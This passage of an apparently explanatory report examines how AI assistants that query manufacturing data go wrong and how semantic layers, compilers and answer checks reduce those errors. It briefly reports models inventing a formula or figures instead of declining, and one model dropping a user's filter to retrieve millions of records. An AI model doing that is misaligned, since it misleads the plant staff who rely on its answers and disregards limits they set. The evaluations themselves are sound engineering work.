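A maintenance planner who reads that a pump's vibration is "unchanged" may put off a bearing repair until the next planned shutdown, and the bearing may fail before then. If ten seal leaks are miscoded as bearing faults, a technician may replace a sound bearing and leave the leaking seal in place. The storeroom may then order more bearings based on the same records and have no seal when the pump needs one.

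Inaccurate stock records can also mislead a planner. Auditors at the US Department of Defense Office of Inspector General checked 217 part numbers for the F-35 fighter jet and found that the records for 19% of them did not match the warehouse stock. An AI assistant could read those records accurately and still send a technician to collect a part that isn't there.

A wrong answer can also affect people outside the plant. Bhetwal and colleagues, who tested small models on drug-manufacturing data, give the example of staff approving a cleaning cycle based on an incorrect record. The next batch through that equipment could carry contamination to patients.

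### Why a false all-clear is harder to notice

A false alarm is a wrong conclusion that there is a defect, a fault or a need for action. Someone usually discovers the error by checking. For example, a technician opens a pump, finds a healthy bearing and complains about the assistant.

When an assistant wrongly reports that a machine is healthy, nobody inspects it. A pump with a worn bearing, for example, keeps running, as it would if the answer were right. If the bearing fails three weeks later, the repair crew investigates the bearing, and few people will remember that somebody had asked the assistant about it. If the bearing lasts until a scheduled replacement, the plant may never learn that the answer was wrong.

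A plant that relies on user complaints to judge its assistant will hear mostly about false alarms, even if false all-clears cost it more. Engineers who tune the assistant to reduce complaints may therefore make it less likely to report a fault, which would increase the number of false all-clears that nobody reports.

A corrective action at the wrong station involves both errors, a false alarm about S5 and a false all-clear about S4. The plant will probably discover the false alarm first, when it finds that the testers are working properly, which at least gives someone a reason to ask where the voids came from.

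### An invented cost example

The figures in this example are invented. Staff at a plant ask an assistant 100 questions a month about whether a machine needs attention, and five of the questions concern a machine with a real fault. The assistant misses 20% of those faults, or one a month, and the resulting failure costs $200,000. It also raises a false alarm on 5% of the other 95 questions, which leads to an average of 4.75 unnecessary inspections a month at $2,000 each, or $9,500 in total.

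The assistant is right 94.25% of the time, and its errors cost $209,500 a month. The single missed fault accounts for more than 95% of that sum.

The same figures show how hard it is to find the missed fault. In an average month, the assistant raises 8.75 alarms, and staff inspect every machine it flags. It also gives 91.25 all-clears, one of which is wrong. Inspecting those machines too would cost $182,500, nearly as much as the failure it would prevent.

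Accuracy alone is therefore a poor way to choose an assistant. The three assistants in the table are all 95% accurate, each making five errors in 100 questions. The table gives the cost of those errors for critical pumps, where a missed fault costs $200,000, and for small fans, where it costs $500. An inspection costs $2,000 in both cases.

| Assistant | Missed faults | False alarms | Cost, critical pumps | Cost, small fans |
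|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | $208,000 | $8,500 |
| B | 4 | 1 | $802,000 | $4,000 |
| C, which always reports "no fault" | 5 | 0 | $1,000,000 | $2,500 |

A is the cheapest for the pumps and the most expensive for the fans. If two assistants make the same number of errors and a missed fault costs more than a false alarm, the one that misses fewer faults is cheaper. C gets its 95% without reading any data, because most machines are healthy.

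A less accurate assistant can be the better buy. One that found all five faults but raised 15 false alarms would be 85% accurate, and its errors on the pumps would cost $30,000 a month. A buyer needs separate rates for missed faults and false alarms, along with the share of questions that concern a real fault.

False alarms also have an effect that the table leaves out, which is that people who keep finding healthy machines may stop checking. In the first example, more than half of the alarms are false (4.75 of 8.75). The F-35's logistics software, which tracks maintenance and parts, shows how this problem can develop without a language model. *F-35 Sustainment* (2020), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reports that users at all five sites GAO visited said electronic part records were often wrong, corrupt or missing. The software then signalled that crews should ground a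 jet, even when they knew the parts were correctly installed.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that users at one site told the auditors they had between zero and 400 such record problems a week over six months of 2019. Squadron leaders sometimes flew a jet despite a software warning. They may have been right each time, but a crew that routinely overrides false warnings is more likely to override a true one.

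### How one error becomes several records

A wrong answer can persist after the conversation ends if someone copies it into the plant's records. For example, someone might record the unsupported conclusion that a cool curing oven caused the voids at the bonding station, even if the real cause was adhesive that thickened in cold weather.

1. An engineer copies the assistant's sentence into the weekly quality report.
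2. A colleague opens a corrective-action file and enters "low curing temperature" as the cause.
3. The file leads to a work order to recalibrate the oven. The technician finds nothing wrong, but the form requires a code, so the job closes as a temperature fault.
4. The weather warms up, the voids stop, and the quality team closes the file as a success.
5. The next winter the voids return. Another engineer asks what usually causes them, and the assistant finds a report, a corrective-action file and a work order that all point to the oven.

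The second engineer's three findings all came from one guess, although they seem independent. Checking the query or the new summary would reveal no error, because the query is correct and the summary matches existing records. The guess also has more authority than before, because it is now recorded under an employee's name in a field that normally holds the result of an investigation.

A false all-clear distorts later queries because it leads people not to create records. If an engineer reads that bonding quality is excellent and decides not to open a nonconformance report (NCR), next month's query finds one NCR fewer, and the missing report then counts as further evidence of good quality.

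Correcting the first record doesn't correct the copies, and a plant can't easily find those copies unless it knows where each statement came from. Systems like the one in *Plant Memory* feed maintenance records to AI agents, so a wrong cause in those records could become advice as soon as the next job. How often this happens in working plants is unknown.

### The public record of incidents

As of December 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case in which an analytics assistant's wrong answer led to a defective lot, a breakdown or an injury at a named plant, though a few cases come close.

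The best documented case is *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a small manufacturer of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The company told inspectors that it had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and the FDA cited it for not reviewing these documents properly. The company had also shipped products without process validation, the work that shows a process reliably makes what it should. It said it hadn't known validation was required because the AI agent never mentioned it.

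The company took the lack of a warning from the agent as a sign that nothing was wrong, much as the model did with the empty table for "BOND-1". But Purolea's agents wrote documents and, as far as the letter shows, did not query production data. AI was only one of the plant's problems. The inspectors also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter does not link the products to any injury.

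FDA warning letters that mention AI are rare. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts this one as the fourth. Hubmayr's *What You’re Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, on a pharmaceutical engineering society's blog, calls it the first to cite inappropriate use of AI under the FDA's drug-manufacturing rules.

In *Industrial AI*, Yuzifovich describes a maintenance error by an assistant that his team tested on a prospective customer's equipment manuals. One manual did not give the grade of grease for a lubrication point, and the assistant recommended WD-40, a solvent that would have ruined the machine. The article presents the error in an imagined scene with an engineer beside the equipment, but it occurred in testing and damaged nothing. Yuzifovich is chief technology officer of GlobalLogic, which is developing a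 product to prevent such errors.

Ford's recalls are weaker evidence of harm from AI errors than some headlines suggest. In *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Ford hired the engineers over three years to train junior staff and reprogram ineffective AI tools. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. The article doesn't trace any of that cost to a particular AI error, and the only AI tool it describes in detail is a camera system that checks connections on the assembly line.

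The OECD's AI incident monitor took a similar view of the story. Its entry, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), classifies it as "Complementary Information" rather than an incident because the coverage reported no harm to health, safety, rights or the environment. By that reasoning, a wrong answer that led a plant to lose a pump but hurt nobody might not count as an incident either.

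Anonymous posts in 2026 described companies that had relied for months on business figures invented by an AI assistant. Nobody has verified these posts, so they are not evidence of how often this happens.

The record may be short because few wrong answers have caused damage. Plants may catch most of them first, and assistants that query plant data are still new. Damage may also go unreported. A company that ships a bad lot has little reason to publish the cause, and investigators who examine a broken machine may never see the question somebody typed into an assistant a month earlier. The record is too short to show which explanation matters more.

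### What bad records have cost without AI

Accidents and audits that did not involve AI show what can happen when people rely on incomplete or false records, though they can't show how often AI assistants go wrong.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an optional exit door, came off a Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) concludes that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing before Boeing delivered the airplane.

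Boeing's staff had opened the plug in the factory in September 2023 to reach five faulty rivets. Company rules required a removal record in the MES, which would have listed the steps for putting the bolts back and called for an inspection. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed. The inspector who gave the final approval for the rivet work checked that every recorded step had a signature but did not look at the airplane.

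An analytics assistant could have made the same mistake even with a correct query. A search for removal records on that airplane would have returned zero rows, which is easy to read as meaning that nobody had removed anything. But staff used a separate log to coordinate repairs, and an entry from 18 September recorded that a mechanic was opening the door. Comparing the two systems would have shown that a record was missing.

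The paperwork was also wrong outside the MES. Earlier that month, a contractor's mechanic had signed that he had replaced the rivets when he hadn't, later explaining that he had confused the airplane with another one. On the day he signed, Boeing's quality staff recorded that the rivets were "just painted over". They caught the false entry because it didn't match the rivets, whereas the later approval relied on signatures alone.

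A refinery explosion in Philadelphia in June 2019 involved missing measurements. A corroded pipe elbow ruptured in a unit that used highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, and Inspectioneering (2022) puts the property damage at an estimated $750 million. Claims Journal's *Safety Board Says Corroded Pipe Led to Philadelphia Refinery Fire* (2019) reports that the refinery had periodically measured the wider pipe system for thinning. WHYY's *Chemical Safety Board says PES refinery explosion ‘did not have to happen’* reports that staff had inspected other parts of the same piping as recently as 2018, but nobody had checked the elbow for corrosion in 45 years.

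The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) notes that inspecting every such component was not required. There is no sign that anyone consulted a database and drew the wrong conclusion. But an assistant that looked up the latest thickness readings for that piping could have accurately reported recent inspections and still revealed nothing about the elbow. To detect the gap, it would have needed to compare the measurements with a list of all the components.

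Missing records can cost money even when the parts are sound. Each F-35 spare part should arrive with an electronic logbook of its history and remaining life. Many parts came without one, and BNN Bloomberg reports that crews could not treat them as ready to install, though the parts had no safety or manufacturing flaws. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of F‑35 Ready‑For‑Issue Spare Parts and Sustainment Performance Incentive Fees* (2019) estimates that the missing logbooks had cost up to $303 million in labour since 2015, and would cost up to $55 million more each year until the problem was fixed.

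Crews kept the jets flying by tracking the missing details by hand, and the auditors warned that this put aircrews at risk. If someone enters 100 flying hours for a part that has flown 400, every later total will be 300 hours too low, and the part will stay in service past its limit.

### Whether existing safeguards are enough

Plants were built on the assumption that people and instruments make mistakes. A high-temperature alarm sounds regardless of what an assistant has written about the bearing. An interlock, a device that blocks or stops a dangerous operation, can shut the pump down automatically. Inspectors test parts before they ship, and technicians look at a machine before they take it apart. On this view, the plant's existing checks can catch an assistant's wrong answer as they would any other error.

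The argument is good for injuries and major accidents, at least where the assistant can't operate equipment. Fu and Gabriel's power-plant assistant, for example, has no write access to the control system, so its errors can't disable an alarm. Safeguards also lower the average cost of a missed fault. In the invented example, preventing 90% of the failures that follow a missed fault would reduce that cost from $200,000 to $20,000.

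That is still ten times the price of an inspection. The safeguards would have to prevent about 95% of those failures to bring the cost of missed faults down to the cost of the plant's false alarms. An alarm that trips a pump at the last moment may also protect the building but come too late to save the bearing, and the plant still loses production.

Safeguards are less reliable when they depend on the same data as the assistant. If the frozen vibration sensor also feeds the alarm, the alarm stays silent while the assistant reports that nothing has changed. Some checks happen only if a record or a person triggers them, as the missing inspection at Boeing showed. A planner who reads a false all-clear may cancel the inspection that would have exposed the error.

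Hallucination accounts for fewer than 10% of recorded enterprise AI failures, by one vendor's count, so a plant that worries only about invented facts will overlook most of the ways AI projects fail. But the count covers only failures that somebody noticed and recorded, and silent errors are easy to miss.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. Suppose 8 of 100 recorded failures are hallucinations, and that companies record only 10% of their hallucinations but 90% of their other failures. There would then be 80 actual hallucinations and about 102 other failures, so hallucinations would make up 44% of the total. The real recording rates are unknown, and the true share could be much closer to the vendor's figure.

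Like other hallucination rates, the count also depends on what the vendor includes, and faulty data or misread questions may fall under other headings. A share of failures also doesn't show how many answers per 100 questions are wrong or how much each wrong answer costs, and a plant needs both figures to decide how much checking to pay for.

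## Fixing definitions and relations before the model writes a query

Many of the wrong answers described so far start with a choice that someone at the plant could have made in advance. The quality department knows whether first-pass yield counts reworked units, and the maintenance department knows which sensor belongs to which pump. A model that has to infer these facts for every question will sometimes get them wrong. One group of remedies records these definitions and relations once. The model then interprets the user's question, and ordinary software does as much of the counting, joining and calculating as possible.

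A semantic layer is a maintained set of definitions that ties business terms and measures to exact tables, columns and formulas. In *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, the layer also limits which joins and filters a query may use. A knowledge graph similarly defines relations, such as which sensors monitor which machine.

### What an entry for first-pass yield settles

The three queries for the bonding station's yield returned 90%, 78.3% and 98% because the model had no instructions on which column to read or which rows to count. An entry in a semantic layer can provide them. The entry below is invented, but it follows the format Pillai (2026) used in *GROUND* for simulated car dealerships.

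```yaml
first_pass_yield:
  synonyms: [FPY, right first time]
  base_table: units
  grain: one row per unit
  expression: "100.0 * COUNT(CASE WHEN first_result = 'PASS' THEN 1 END) / COUNT(*)"
  required_filters: [exclude_trial_units, exclude_cancelled_orders]
  time_column: first_inspected_at
  allowed_groupings: [station, product, shift, week]
```

The expression uses the first inspection result, which rules out the 98% figure. The grain, meaning what one row stands for, rules out the join that counted some units several times and produced 78.3%. The required filters remove trial parts, which the model would otherwise have no basis for excluding. The list of groupings omits the defect code because a unit with three faults would fall into three groups.

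With this entry, the model only has to request `first_pass_yield` for station S4 between two dates. Software can then build the SQL from the entry, so every user who asks for that measure gets the same calculation.

The model can still request the wrong measure. If the layer also defines final yield and an engineer asks for "the yield", the model may choose final yield, and the software will correctly calculate it as 98%. The entry also can't correct the records, so defects that an inspector logged against the wrong station remain assigned to that station.

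### Definitions that the model reads

The simplest semantic layer is a document of definitions that the program adds to the model's instructions, but the model may still write a query that doesn't follow the definitions. Rumiantsau and Fokeev distinguish this kind of layer from one that software enforces by building the query itself and rejecting any measure the layer doesn't define.

Kim and colleagues, at the South Korean university POSTECH, measured how much such definitions help at the shoe midsole plant whose operators write their own SQL. They extracted the plant's business terms and formulas from the tables, forms, reports and old queries in its MES and saved them as text files. Then they gave GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, eight requests at each of four levels of detail and repeated each request ten times, for 320 runs. The requests ranged from finding yesterday's output on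 one line to finding the product model with the highest production, the shop-floor equivalent of a best-seller, and how far each line had met its target for that product.

| What the semantic layer contained | Pass rate (80 runs each) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Descriptions of tables and columns | 0.44 |
| Also business terms, abbreviations and rules for measures | 0.55 |
| Also reusable functions taken from existing SQL | 0.80 |

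Without the layer, the model failed even the simplest lookup every time. This is a weak baseline, since few sites would install an assistant without describing their tables to it. The increase from 0.55 to 0.80 is more informative. The model already had the rules for each measure, but it did much better when it was given ready-made logic than when it had to turn those rules into SQL.

The size of each step is uncertain because there were only eight requests. The business terms and rules added about nine successful runs, fewer than the ten that a single request would have added by going from always failing to always passing. With the full layer, about 20% of runs (16 of 80) still failed. Kim and colleagues recommend more specific wording for these failures, which puts some of the work back on the operator.

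Rumiantsau and Fokeev saw a similar limit when they gave stronger models a document of definitions. Most of the remaining failures involved calculations the document didn't cover, such as percentiles, correlations and rankings with a threshold. They expect a longer document to fix these failures. But the analyst who wrote the first one already knew the dataset, so a plant without that knowledge may get worse results.

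Pillai, who works at the car-services company Cox Automotive, tested whether enforcing the definitions as well helps. Before each query ran, software checked it for the approved formula, joins, filters and access rules, and sent faulty queries back to the model with a list of errors. The table shows the share of correct results with Claude Opus 4.8, first on simulated dealership data and then on real complaints to the US vehicle-safety regulator.

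| What the model had | Simulated dealerships | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 0% | 65% |
| Approved definitions | 50% | 68% |
| Definitions, joins, access rules and automatic checks | 95% | 100% |

Opus 4.8 had no access to the simulated company's definition of "service revenue", which covers only closed retail orders at active dealers, so the 0% doesn't mean that it can't write SQL.

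Pillai concludes that only enforcement guarantees compliance, and gives access rules as the main evidence. With definitions alone, the model returned data the user wasn't allowed to see on about a third of the questions, but nobody had told the model what the user was allowed to see. The full system did include the access rules, and only 9 of 82 queries on the dealership data needed correction. So most of the improvement probably came from the extra information, with the checks catching a few remaining errors.

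Those checks still matter in a plant, where one missing filter can change a decision. They also worked with every model Pillai tried, including Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. On a set of deliberately difficult questions, none of Llama's queries broke a filter or access rule, but only 25% of its results were right. The perfect compliance is partly a result of the test design, because the same code checked and scored the queries.

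### Letting software write the SQL

A stricter design doesn't let the model write any SQL. Yi Ai (2026), in *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, tested one on a public set of insurance questions. It works in four steps:

1. The model picks out the phrases in the question that name a thing, a measure or a value.
2. Software matches these to approved definitions and lists the permitted routes between the tables.
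3. The model chooses from those options and submits a plan. It cannot name a table, column or join.
4. Software checks the plan, then either compiles it into SQL or refuses.

The compiler calculates each measure separately at its own level and joins the results afterwards. For the bonding station, it would calculate the yield from 100 units and count the 25 defect records separately, so the defects could never inflate the number of units.

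Ai compared this system with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, writing SQL from the table structure alone. Each system answered 38 questions three times.

| Outcome | Model writes the SQL | Compiler writes the SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions right on all three runs | 21 of 38 | 37 of 38 |
| Runs that returned a wrong result | 29 of 114 | 0 of 114 |
| Runs that refused to answer | 0 of 114 | 1 of 114 |

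Seven more of the first system's runs matched the expected result, but the LLM judge flagged their queries as likely to fail on other data.

The lack of wrong results is impressive, but the comparison favours the compiler. Ai developed the compiler while looking at these questions, and the model that wrote its own SQL received none of the definitions. Ai also removed six of the original 44 questions after seeing the systems' answers, mostly because their reference queries were faulty or incompatible. On all 44, the compiler's system got 38 right on every run, and the model writing its own SQL got 22 right on every run. The experiment shows that the whole package can work on insurance data, but not how much of the gain came from the compiler.

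Commercial products use the same principle. dbt Labs sells data-modelling software with a semantic layer, which two of its employees, Ganz and Perigaud (2026), benchmarked in *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL*. They ran 11 of the insurance questions 20 times each. They tested the semantic layer and text-to-SQL on the original tables, then added three tables that joined some of the originals.

| Model and method | Original tables | With three added tables |
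|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing SQL | 64.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, semantic layer | 72.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, writing SQL | 64.5% | 84.1% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, semantic layer | 72.7% | 100% |

The added tables raised the accuracy of model-written SQL by 20 to 25 percentage points, and switching to the semantic layer added another 8 to 16. A plant with hundreds of fragmented MES tables might therefore improve accuracy a lot just by preparing a few clear ones, as Jeong did with the battery plant's sensor data.

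The layer scored 72.7% on the original tables because it answered eight of the 11 questions correctly every time and always returned an error message for the other three, which needed more joins than it could make. When the models wrote their own SQL for those three questions, Sonnet was right 70% of the time and GPT-5.3 Codex was right every time, so the error messages replaced some answers that would have been correct.

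The layer returns a correct result only if the model picks the right measure and groupings. Ganz and Perigaud explain this themselves, so they go too far when they write elsewhere in the article that the layer never silently returns wrong data. Their near-perfect scores also come from tables that an LLM designed specifically to answer these 11 questions.

The eleven questions in dbt's Semantic Layer benchmark can no longer separate the leading products. *How PyDough Reached 100% Accuracy on dbt's Semantic Layer Benchmark* (Muller-Molina, 2026) reports 220 correct answers out of 220 for a rival vendor's system that profiles the database automatically. This suggests that a site may not have to write every definition by hand. But automatic profiling can't determine whether the plant's official yield includes trial parts, even if it finds that a column contains PASS and FAIL.

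### Putting the plant's relations in a graph

Maintenance questions often depend more on relations than on formulas. For example, to find which sensors could reveal an overheating compressor, an assistant working from separate files has to match a list of faults with a list of sensors. A knowledge graph already stores the links between them.

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* tested this on 139 of the maintenance scenarios from *AssetOpsBench*. The researchers loaded the benchmark's equipment, sensors, faults and events into a graph of 12,647 nodes. GPT-4 then wrote queries for the graph, the database ran them, and GPT-4 put the results into words. This setup passed 82% of the scenarios, compared with 65% for agents that worked from the original files. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reached 83%.

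The researchers also wrote handlers, fixed programs that recognise a type of question and return an answer without using an LLM. These passed 137 scenarios (99%) and averaged 63 milliseconds, compared with six to eleven seconds for the model-written queries.

Neither result transfers directly to a plant. The researchers develop the graph database they tested, and they wrote the handlers for this benchmark's question types. For 53 of the 139 scenarios, the handlers returned domain knowledge the researchers had prepared, without reading the graph. Some of those scenarios require a forecast or a search for anomalies, which a graph query can't perform. The 99% therefore shows how well engineers can do when they know the questions in advance.

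The gain from 65% to 82% is also less certain than it looks, because the two figures come from different scoring methods. When the researchers applied the benchmark's own criteria, GPT-4 completed 66.5% of the scenarios and GPT-4.1 completed 70.8%, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 working from files, but a different LLM did the grading. The researchers ran each test once, on clean data. They didn't try the same records in an ordinary SQL database, so the benefit may come partly from organising the data at all, whether as a graph or as tables.

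The description of a large graph can also overwhelm the model. One Bosch graph covers more than 15 plants, 2,700 production lines and 16,000 machines. Its structure follows an ontology, a formal description of the types of things in the graph and how they can relate. In *Enhancing Manufacturing Knowledge Access with LLMs and Context-aware Prompting*, Monka, Grangel-González and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4 writes better graph queries if it sees only the concepts relevant to each question. A search step picked the 25 closest matches to the question's wording, along with their neighbours.

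Three experts rated the queries for 17 business questions on a scale from 0 to 4. On average, the correctness ratings rose by 23.2% and the completeness ratings by 29.7%. These are relative increases, not percentage points of accuracy. In one comparison, average correctness rose from 2.54 to 3.14. A score of 2 meant that the query was valid but had the wrong meaning, and a 3 meant that it was correct but didn't use the ontology quite as intended.

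Cutting the ontology down accounts for less than half of that rise. With the same brief descriptions but only the relevant concepts, the rating reached 2.79. The rest came from adding those concepts' full definitions, which fit because there were fewer concepts. The full definitions matter because everyday words can mislead. In the standards-based ontology that the experts used for their ratings, "equipment" means a plant, line or station, but engineers often use the word for a machine. A valid query for the equipment on a line could therefore count the wrong things.

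### Building and updating the definitions

Writing all these definitions can be a big job in an old plant. *Design and Implementation of Aletheia* (García Marín) describes a semantic layer for a steel plant with three databases, 2,118 tables and 31,735 fields. Many names were abbreviations, and the databases often didn't declare which tables belonged together. An LLM drafted the descriptions and proposed the links, and software rejected any draft that referred to a nonexistent column.

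The cloud computing for this cost about $2,500, and the system that later proposed corrections cost about $10. Those figures exclude the time people spent building the system and reviewing its proposals. The plant had no permanent committee to check every description, so many of them probably remain unverified LLM guesses. Reviewers had merged 35 corrections by the end of the evaluation. But the system looks for errors only after a user gives negative feedback, so the number of corrections is a poor guide to how many errors remain among the 31,735 fields.

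Corrections need review because users can be wrong too. In one case, a user complained when the system correctly answered that the requested information was unavailable. The system classified the complaint as a user error and changed nothing. If it had treated every complaint as evidence of a faulty definition, it would gradually have damaged correct definitions.

Few organisations have done much of this work. *The Case for a Semantic Layer*, a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research (Lefebvre, Wixom and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 21% of executives surveyed in 2024 rated their organisation's data curation as somewhat or very well developed. The briefing advises starting with the most important data and making one person accountable for the layer. A plant could begin with first-pass yield, downtime and overdue work orders, and add other measures as people ask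 for them. The plant also needs a way to keep old results comparable when a definition changes.

Ai considers a compiler worth the effort when many questions reuse the same stable definitions, the queries are complex, and a believable wrong answer is expensive. Monthly quality reports meet these conditions. For one-off questions about a small database, Ai suggests giving the model definitions to read and letting it write the SQL.

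### Questions that no definition covers

People will ask questions that a plant's definitions don't cover, however many it writes. An engineer investigating a new type of defect may need a comparison that nobody has made before. A compiled system has to reject the question until someone extends the layer. Ganz and Perigaud recommend letting the model write its own SQL for such exploratory questions, which brings back the risk of silent errors. Users would then need to see which answers came from approved definitions and which came from SQL the model wrote.

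Telling the model not to invent measures helps but isn't reliable. In Pillai's difficult set, one question called for a year-over-year change, which the semantic layer didn't define. Claude Opus 4.8 made up a formula on all three runs instead of declining to answer.

A small omission in the layer can also spoil the results for a measure it defines. In an early version of Pillai's system, a query for the fourth quarter of 2025 filtered on "Q4 2025", but the table stored "2025-Q4". The query returned no data, even though the formula and access rules were correct. Pillai fixed this by adding a rule that queries must always use date ranges.

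### When the definition itself is wrong

A mistake in a shared definition also affects every answer that uses it. Suppose someone enters `final_result` instead of `first_result` in the definition of first-pass yield. Every answer about the bonding station's first-pass yield that week would then be 98%, no matter who asked or how they phrased the question. Because the answers agreed, the wrong number would look more trustworthy. If the model wrote new SQL each time, two engineers might get different figures and ask why.

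Definitions taken from old queries can repeat those queries' mistakes. Kim and colleagues built their reusable functions from the midsole plant's existing SQL, which is a sensible way to capture how the plant works. But if an old report had counted reworked units twice, a function copied from it would do the same, and the error would become part of an official definition.

The knowledge-graph researchers' first instructions gave GPT-4o the wrong property names for faults, so it wrote queries for data that wasn't there and passed only 30% of the scenarios about faults. Correcting the instructions raised this to 93%. With the definitions kept in one place, a single correction fixed a whole class of questions. The researchers could see the problem because they had expected answers to compare with, which plants seldom have.

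They also tried filling gaps in the graph with an LLM's knowledge. When the graph had no entry for a type of machine, the model listed its likely faults and the sensors that detect them, and the system used that list to answer later questions. An LLM judge passed the answers based on these additions in 72 of 88 scenarios. The researchers tagged each added fact as model-generated because it might be wrong. If the tag doesn't appear in the answer, a maintenance planner could mistake a model's guess for the plant's own records.

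A plant can test an entry before anyone relies on it by calculating the measure by hand for a known period. If the test covers an uneventful week, a wrong entry could go unnoticed, as could the careless join. Ai dealt with a similar problem by altering the test database so that a careless join gave a different result from a correct one. For first-pass yield, a good test week would include reworked units, units with several defects and a few trial parts.

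## Checking answers and declining to answer

Even with fixed definitions, a model can request the wrong measure, a sensor can freeze, and a summary can name a cause that nobody has investigated. Software can catch some of these errors by checking each answer before anyone sees it. If an answer fails a check, the assistant can try again or decline to answer (abstention).

### Six checks and what gets past them

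The examples in this table mostly come from the bonding station, S4, where 90 of 100 units passed inspection the first time.

| Check | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does every name exist? | A search for BOND-1 | A search for S3, the riveting station |
| Is an empty result plausible? | No NCRs at a station that usually has six a week | A wrong result that contains rows |
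| Are the data fresh and complete? | A defect count that lacks the night shift's laboratory results | A sensor that has drifted |
| Does a second, independent query agree? | A join that turns a yield of 90% into 78.3% | A misreading that both queries share |
| Do totals match a trusted report? | 115 units counted against an order for 100 | Defects logged at the wrong station |
| Does each sentence trace to a row? | A figure that no query returned | A real figure that answers a different question |

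Software can check the column names in a query before it runs. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the column names from an Oracle database's catalogue and compared every column in its queries with that catalogue. The software fixed predictable errors, such as a missing prefix, and sent the model a list of the rest. On 500 questions about a standard supply-chain test database, the share of queries that failed to run fell from 97.6% to 2.6%. But only 62.6% of the answers were right, so about 35% of the queries ran and returned a wrong result. A hand-written description of the tables had already brought accuracy to 62.0% without the check. The check also covers only columns, not filter values such as BOND-1.

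An empty result is more plausible for a station that has few NCRs. If S4 averages 6.5 NCRs a week and they arise independently, it will have none in only about 0.15% of weeks, so an empty result is worth checking. A station that averages one a week will have none in 37% of weeks. *MCI-SQL* treats both an empty table and a count of zero as suspect, so its check also covers queries that return only a count.

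A model that tries again may not find the missing data. When Li and colleagues tested models on live data services, the models made few retries, mostly with synonyms, and none worked. One model dropped the filter and received 42.6 million records. A retry should therefore look up the valid values, and the software should reject any retry that drops a filter the user asked for.

Software can check that data are fresh by comparing the time of the latest record with the current time, and that they are complete by comparing the number of records with the number expected. KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* describes an error that such a check would catch. GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model, read a file of 40 orders and reported that shipping times had fallen from 3.2 days for orders placed in the first week to 1.0 day for those placed in the third. But seven of the ten third-week orders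 had not arrived yet, so only the fastest had a delivery time. Repair times from work orders can mislead in the same way, because the slowest of the recent jobs are still open.

A second query is a useful check only if it is independent of the first. Researchers often ask one model for many queries and use agreement among the results as a measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues, whose SQL experts reviewed answers on a public benchmark, sampled 50 queries per question. For the most accurate of their four models, a right answer had more agreement than a wrong one only about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Queries from one model tend to share its misunderstandings. A query from a different model or a prepared function is better evidence, though either would still use the same bad data if a sensor had frozen.

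A total can match even when its parts are wrong, since the plant's defect count is the same whether the voids are counted under S4 or S5. The trusted report must also use a separate source, because if it is built from the same incomplete copy of the database that the assistant uses, both will lack the same records.

Tracing a statement to the rows behind it requires provenance, a record of the query, data and definitions used to produce the statement. Software can then check whether each figure appears in the returned rows. In the KDnuggets test, the model wrote that only 22 of 50 orders had delivery dates and the other 28 were pending. The file had 40 orders, 18 of them pending, and no code had calculated the 50 or the 28. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because 22 and 28 add up to 50.

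Conclusions are harder to trace to source data than numbers are. An assistant that says "Low curing temperature caused the voids" can cite real rows for the temperature and the voids, but no row shows that one caused the other.

*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) tested several of these checks together. Before a query ran, software looked for unknown tables and columns and for forbidden joins. Afterwards, it checked that the query had applied the required filters and dates and that the result was neither empty nor impossible. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But 14 of the 86 answers that passed during development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a separate validation test. All the checks relied on the same semantic layer, so a mistake in a definition could get past them all. *PV-SQL* (2026) adds a check that extracts requirements from the question's wording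 and tests whether the SQL meets them, but its rules don't cover every requirement specific to a field.

### What a refusal costs

Two measures describe an assistant that sometimes declines to answer:

coverage = questions answered ÷ questions asked

risk = wrong answers given ÷ answers given

Suppose an assistant would answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a check stops 70% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones.

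| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the check | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by the check | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Given to users | 720 | 60 | 780 |

Coverage is 780 ÷ 1,000, or 78%. Risk falls from 20% to 60 ÷ 780, or 7.7%. If the assistant refused 220 questions at random, its risk would stay at about 20%, so a cautious assistant isn't necessarily more accurate.

Refusals can also fail to prevent wrong answers. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes an assistant for Chicago crime data that first checks whether a question is relevant to the database. In each run, it refused about 8 of 96 test questions, while another 4 to 6 queries ran and returned wrong results, which a relevance check cannot detect. With detailed instructions, a simpler version without the check answered 92.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.8% for the full version.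 The two versions also differed in another component, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

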